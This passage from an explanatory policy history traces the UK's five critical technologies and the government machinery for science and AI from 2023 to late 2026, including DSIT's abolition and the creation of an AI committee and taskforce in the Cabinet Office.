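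Some of the government's promises applied specifically to the five technologies. It would set a minimum share of public purchasing to support innovation in them, clarify which regulators were responsible for each, and plan how to protect them from hostile states. But DSIT listed outcomes to reach by 2030 for each of the other nine strands and none for the critical technologies, although the Lords committee had asked for measurable targets in such chosen areas.

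Strategies and money followed within the year. DSIT's *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2024), a progress update of 9 February 2024, gives these commitments:

| Technology | Main policy document | Main funding announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI regulation white paper, March 2023 | Over £1.5 billion for computing infrastructure |
| Quantum technologies | National Quantum Strategy, March 2023 | £2.5 billion over ten years from 2024 |
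| Future telecommunications | Wireless Infrastructure Strategy, April 2023 | Up to £100 million by the end of 2024–25 |
| Semiconductors | National Semiconductor Strategy, May 2023 | Up to £1 billion over ten years, including up to £200 million in 2023–25 |
| Engineering biology | National Vision for Engineering Biology, December 2023 | £2 billion over ten years |

The largest sums were spread over a decade, so they depended on later governments. In February 2024 officials were still planning how to direct the £2 billion for engineering biology. It is hard to tell how much of the support resulted from designating the technologies as critical. Britain had run a £1 billion quantum programme since 2014. The new quantum strategy came out in the same month as the framework, so officials must have been writing it before ministers announced the list.

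The same doubt applies to AI. In the white paper, the government proposed five principles for regulators to apply across the economy. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on safe AI. In November it held the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the need to manage the risks of the most advanced systems. It also launched the AI Safety Institute to research those risks. A new Central AI Risk Function brought departments together to identify and assess AI risks and link that work to the National Risk Register. In February 2024 ministers made a case for future binding requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

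The white paper was the only one of these measures that had appeared in the framework. DSIT linked its later work on AI to the rapid progress of commercial systems since late 2022. Listing AI as a critical technology may have made it easier to find money and attention for it, but the government would probably have had to respond to that progress anyway.

### New money and lost money

The framework came with £370 million that DSIT described as new. Rathbone objected that the research budget had lost £1.6 billion, more than four times as much, a few weeks earlier. When the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, presented the framework to the Commons, MPs pressed her about the lost money, and she did not say the government would restore it.

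The two sums measure slightly different things, since a government can reasonably spend less on research overall and more on a few priorities. The objection still matters for this policy because Vallance and McCosh had both told the Lords that the chosen technologies would depend on a broad range of basic research, and the government had promised companies and universities a stable plan. Rathbone thought ministers would now do best to keep to the framework. The government had soon turned its attention away from the lists of eight and seven technologies, and he hoped the list of five would last without excluding other important fields.

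### The first annual review

DSIT had promised that the NSTC would review the list every year, with "a high bar to major change". In December 2023, the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2023) still listed the council as a Cabinet committee under the Prime Minister, with Donelan as deputy chair. The Education Secretary had gained a permanent seat since 2022, but the Environment Secretary still did not have one.

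The February 2024 update came about six weeks after its deadline. In it, DSIT recalled the promise and announced that it was keeping all five technologies "at this stage", so the government had reconsidered the list in at least some form. DSIT mentioned that GO-Science helped it to watch for new technologies, but did not say whether the council had carried out the review, which alternatives anyone had considered or whether officials had scored the technologies again. It renamed the first strand from identifying critical technologies to developing and deploying them, explaining that it now had a plan for each. It also named robotics and advanced materials as technologies that would help the five to succeed.

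The update had a joint foreword by Dame Angela McLean, who had become Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Dave Smith, the new National Technology Adviser. Vallance had held both posts, but they were now split between two people, as participants in the Royal Society debate had recommended.

The government that had chosen the five critical technologies lost the general election on 4 July 2024. Four days later, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Foundation for Science and Technology brought together people from universities, industry, government and investment to discuss how Britain should choose technologies in future. Participants called robotics a foundational technology that deserved priority again, and they also made a case for green technology. They warned that careless weighting could bias a selection and wanted ministers to explain the purpose of any new list.

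## From five technologies to a divided responsibility, July 2024 to December 2026

On 28 April 2025, the Labour government elected under Keir Starmer in July 2024 confirmed all five critical technologies in its *Science and Technology Framework* (2025), which replaced the Conservative paper of the same name. It renamed only future telecommunications, which became "advanced connectivity technologies", and kept the ten strands, now called levers. The first lever still referred to developing and deploying critical technologies, wording that DSIT had adopted in February 2024 in place of identifying them. The list of five had survived the kind of change of government that had worried McCosh, whereas the lists of eight and seven technologies had faded under Conservative-led governments.

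Labour's framework had none of the Conservatives' outcomes for 2030, lead departments or annual reviews, and it introduced the five technologies with the word "including", which left room for others. Ministers cited the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, and a new commercial innovation hub, but did not repeat the promise of a minimum share of public purchasing to support innovation in the critical technologies. They wanted the framework to serve Labour's National Missions, such as clean energy and safer streets, and an Industrial Strategy built around eight sectors.

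The framework already gave AI more attention than the other four critical technologies. Many of its concrete examples concerned AI, including a £300 million programme of computing for researchers, £14 billion that three technology companies had committed to AI infrastructure, and a package of AI tools for civil servants. Outside the list of five, the framework mentioned engineering biology twice and did not mention quantum technologies, semiconductors or advanced connectivity. The new Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps companies deal with regulation, would start with engineering biology, AI, space, and drones and other autonomous technologies. Only the first two were critical technologies, so being on the list did not guarantee early help from the rest of government.

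In June 2025 the government published a Digital and Technologies Sector Plan as part of the Industrial Strategy. In it, ministers named six "frontier technologies", the five critical technologies plus cyber security. Responsibility for cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT that month, according to DSIT (2026). Adding cyber security suits a plan for economic growth, since BEIS had ranked it far above quantum computing in its 2021 ranking by commercial activity. Ministers still left out robotics, which participants at the July 2024 meeting had wanted to restore.

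### The shrinking committee

Under Labour, the Cabinet committee equivalent to Sunak's NSTC had a new name but much the same membership and powers. A UK government list of October 2024 called it Science and Technology. Its terms of reference were to consider science and technology matters in order to drive economic growth and national security. Starmer chaired it, and its 12 other members included the Chancellor and the ministers for defence, health, education, energy, business and transport. The Environment Secretary still had no permanent seat.

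Starmer replaced it in autumn 2025 with a committee called Digital and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office list of May 2026, its job was to consider "matters related to digital transformation and technology". It had four members: the Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and the Science Secretary. The terms of reference no longer mentioned science, but the government elsewhere described the committee as also covering science, research and innovation, as Research Agenda reported in *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

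A committee of four can probably decide faster than a committee of 13, and its decisions still bind every department. It could also invite other ministers when the agenda required them. But the ministers for defence, health, education and transport had lost their permanent seats, and those seats had been McCosh's main reason for expecting progress on government purchasing.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, abolished the Digital and Technology committee in early September. He cut Cabinet committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven, and Research Agenda noted that none of those left had a specific brief for science or technology. Truss had dropped the NSTC when she made similar cuts, but restored it within three weeks. Burnham did not announce a new committee until the end of November, and it covered only AI.

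### The dissolution of DSIT

Burnham had by then also abolished DSIT, which Labour had spent two years enlarging. In 2024 Labour moved the Government Digital Service, which runs shared online services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT along with other digital teams, as the computing institute BCS recounts. Reports that Burnham would close the department began before he entered Downing Street, and the government had confirmed them by the morning of 21 July, according to The Stack (2026).

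Ministers set out the new arrangement the next day in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. The business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* added that BIST would also get UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund.

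The critical technologies therefore ended up in different places:

| Technology | Responsible department from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI | Cabinet Office for strategy, public sector use and the AI Security Institute; BIST for UKRI's research funding and the Sovereign AI Fund; DCMS for the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator |
| Advanced connectivity | DCMS for telecoms policy; BIST for UKRI's research funding |
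| Quantum technologies, semiconductors and engineering biology | Probably BIST, which took on science and "new and emerging sectors" |

The last row is an inference, because ministers did not name any of those three technologies in the fact sheet. They did not mention the list of critical technologies either. Telecoms policy and research, by contrast, are clearly split between departments. DCMS now deals with the networks, while BIST oversees the body that funds research into future ones. Vallance had blamed a similar division for the trouble over 5G.

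### The case for breaking it up

The argument for DSIT in 2023 was that science needed its own representative in the Cabinet. In 2026 the UK government argued almost the reverse, that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all industry, culture and public services. Work on them should therefore go to the departments where it could have the most direct effect. BIST would support new industries from basic research to growing companies, with closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, two public sources of investment. This addresses a problem identified in the Integrated Review, that support faded too early.

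The Investment Security Unit, which screens acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act, also moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST. One department now judges both whether a technology deserves public support and whether to keep foreign investors out of it, two questions that received very different answers in Willetts's story. This may make decisions more consistent, but the department is also responsible for attracting investment, which gives it a reason to screen investors leniently.

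Several former science ministers approved of reuniting science with business. One of them, Greg Clark, who had also chaired the Commons science committee, wrote that "government has too many silos", according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*. University leaders came round to the change within days. Times Higher Education's *Andy Burnham rings the changes in Whitehall* attributed this partly to the government's efforts to win them over and to the sector's habit of going along with whoever funds it. But it also reported a strong case that a larger business department would have more influence in the Cabinet than DSIT had.

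It is less clear how Burnham reached the decision. People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. If so, the idea came from a department that gained from the change. The Institute of Directors, which represents business leaders, could not tell what consultation had taken place.

### Objections and an unfinished transfer

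The trade body techUK and the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies, had tried to stop the closure with an open letter two days before Burnham took office. They wrote that DSIT gave their industry "a single government partner that understands it", and that separating UKRI, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund could slow investment, according to pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. Companies have an interest in keeping a department devoted to them, so the letter is better evidence of what the industry valued than of how well DSIT coordinated the rest of government.

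The Institute for Government had no such interest. Writing for the institute in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called DSIT a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay differences and lost working time are included, and DSIT had only just got through its own. Dunlop thought Burnham should have backed DSIT more strongly if he doubted its effectiveness.

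AI was her main example. DSIT could consider it alongside other emerging technologies, technology infrastructure and the government's own digital strategy. The new AI minister works across two departments, neither of which includes the Government Digital Service. She did not expect a move to the centre to speed up the use of AI in public services, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

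The drawbacks she describes are hard to dispute, since many of the same officials had been through a reorganisation in 2023. Her claim about coordination is weaker. She concedes that DSIT at first had little influence over other departments, and it never held powers over areas such as immigration and tax. Ministers needed a way to settle questions between departments whether or not DSIT existed, and for most of autumn 2026 they had no specialist committee for that.

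Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was more divided. She liked the ambition of embedding science and technology across government but warned that the break-up risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas, and overloading departments" (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Her committee had recently found that delays caused by the July 2024 reorganisation had held back the government's digital plans. It thought the digital service would have been better placed in the Cabinet Office than in DSIT, but considered it unrealistic to reverse the move so late in the parliament. Burnham did move the service, but to DCMS, which surprised many observers.

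On 3 August Onwurah wrote to Reynolds, Lisa Nandy at DCMS and Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office. She asked whether a list published in the press of where each DSIT team would go was accurate, when the transfers would finish and which ministers would be responsible for what. She told reporters that the uncertainty already mattered because somebody needed to be accountable for, for example, an announced closure at the Jodrell Bank observatory (Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*).

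She had asked for answers by 21 August. The three ministers replied on 8 September, seven weeks after the break-up, and admitted that a small number of policy areas and corporate functions still had no confirmed department. They expected to finish by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

A week later Onwurah's committee held a hearing on the closure. The UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists witnesses from the Campaign for Science and Engineering, the Royal Society, the Tony Blair Institute, the Startup Coalition and two policy institutes, but no ministers or civil servants. The MPs planned to ask about the new AI taskforce and the consequences for UKRI.

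The committee was about to lose much of its remit. Commons committees generally follow departments, and with DSIT gone it became the Science and Technology Committee, officially covering only the Government Office for Science. A separate committee would scrutinise BIST. Research Agenda described this as a return to the position before 2023, but AI policy is in one respect harder to follow than it was then, because the AI Security Institute, the research funder and the digital service now answer to three different Secretaries of State. In 2022 one department held both the science budget and industrial policy, and the joint Office for AI linked it to DCMS.

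### AI returns to the Cabinet Office

Burnham kept some coordination at the centre of government. He created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combined Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and put an AI Taskforce in it. The taskforce would direct the government's overall AI strategy and pursue the benefits of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. A prime ministerial adviser on AI would support it.

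Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT until it closed, became Minister for AI jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, with the right to attend Cabinet (Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*). The joint post connects AI strategy with research funding and industrial policy. An advocate of guardrails on superintelligent AI told Fortune (2026) that having a minister for AI in Cabinet was significant. A critic quoted by Times Higher Education welcomed Narayan's appointment but doubted that one minister could bring together the work on supply chains, research and regulation that had all been in DSIT. The post does not cover DCMS, which is now responsible for the digital service and online safety.

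The reasons for central control soon changed. The July fact sheet had presented AI mainly as a source of growth and better services. In the week Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted that he would have to balance domestic priorities with rising geopolitical tensions. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI".

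Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Its researchers wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

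The same day, the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement did not name the committee's other members or its secretariat, and it included no formal terms of reference.

The subject easily meets Vallance's test for what belongs at the centre, because it is serious and no department can deal with it alone. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences in response to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled. He also wanted international agreement on human control of AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Reaching one would involve diplomacy and technical work on standards.

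The new arrangement resembles the one Johnson announced in 2021, but it covers much less and gives the centre more to run:

| | NSTC and OSTS, 2021 | AI committee and AI Taskforce, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Science and technology as a whole, including the choice between technologies | AI |
| Chair of the committee | Prime Minister | Prime Minister |
| Secretariat | OSTS | Not named in the announcement |
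| Strategy | OSTS | AI Taskforce |
| Programmes | Left with departments | AI Security Institute and civil service adoption of AI in the Cabinet Office |

The Cabinet Office now has its own AI staff and programmes, which is closer to what Gideon Henderson wanted for OSTS. The November Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-based cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much the Cabinet Office would control.

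A department that runs programmes can end up assessing a technology it also promotes, which the designers of OSTS had avoided by leaving assessment to GO-Science. The AI Security Institute, which measures the dangers of AI, now belongs to the department responsible for getting the civil service to use AI. This does not seem to have silenced its researchers so far, since they gave the Prime Minister an unwelcome assessment in the institute's letter and he published it.

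The narrower scope also excludes choosing between technologies, which the NSTC had done in 2023. Burnham's committee can decide what departments should do about AI, but it has no evident mandate to decide whether additional money should go to AI, quantum technologies or semiconductors.
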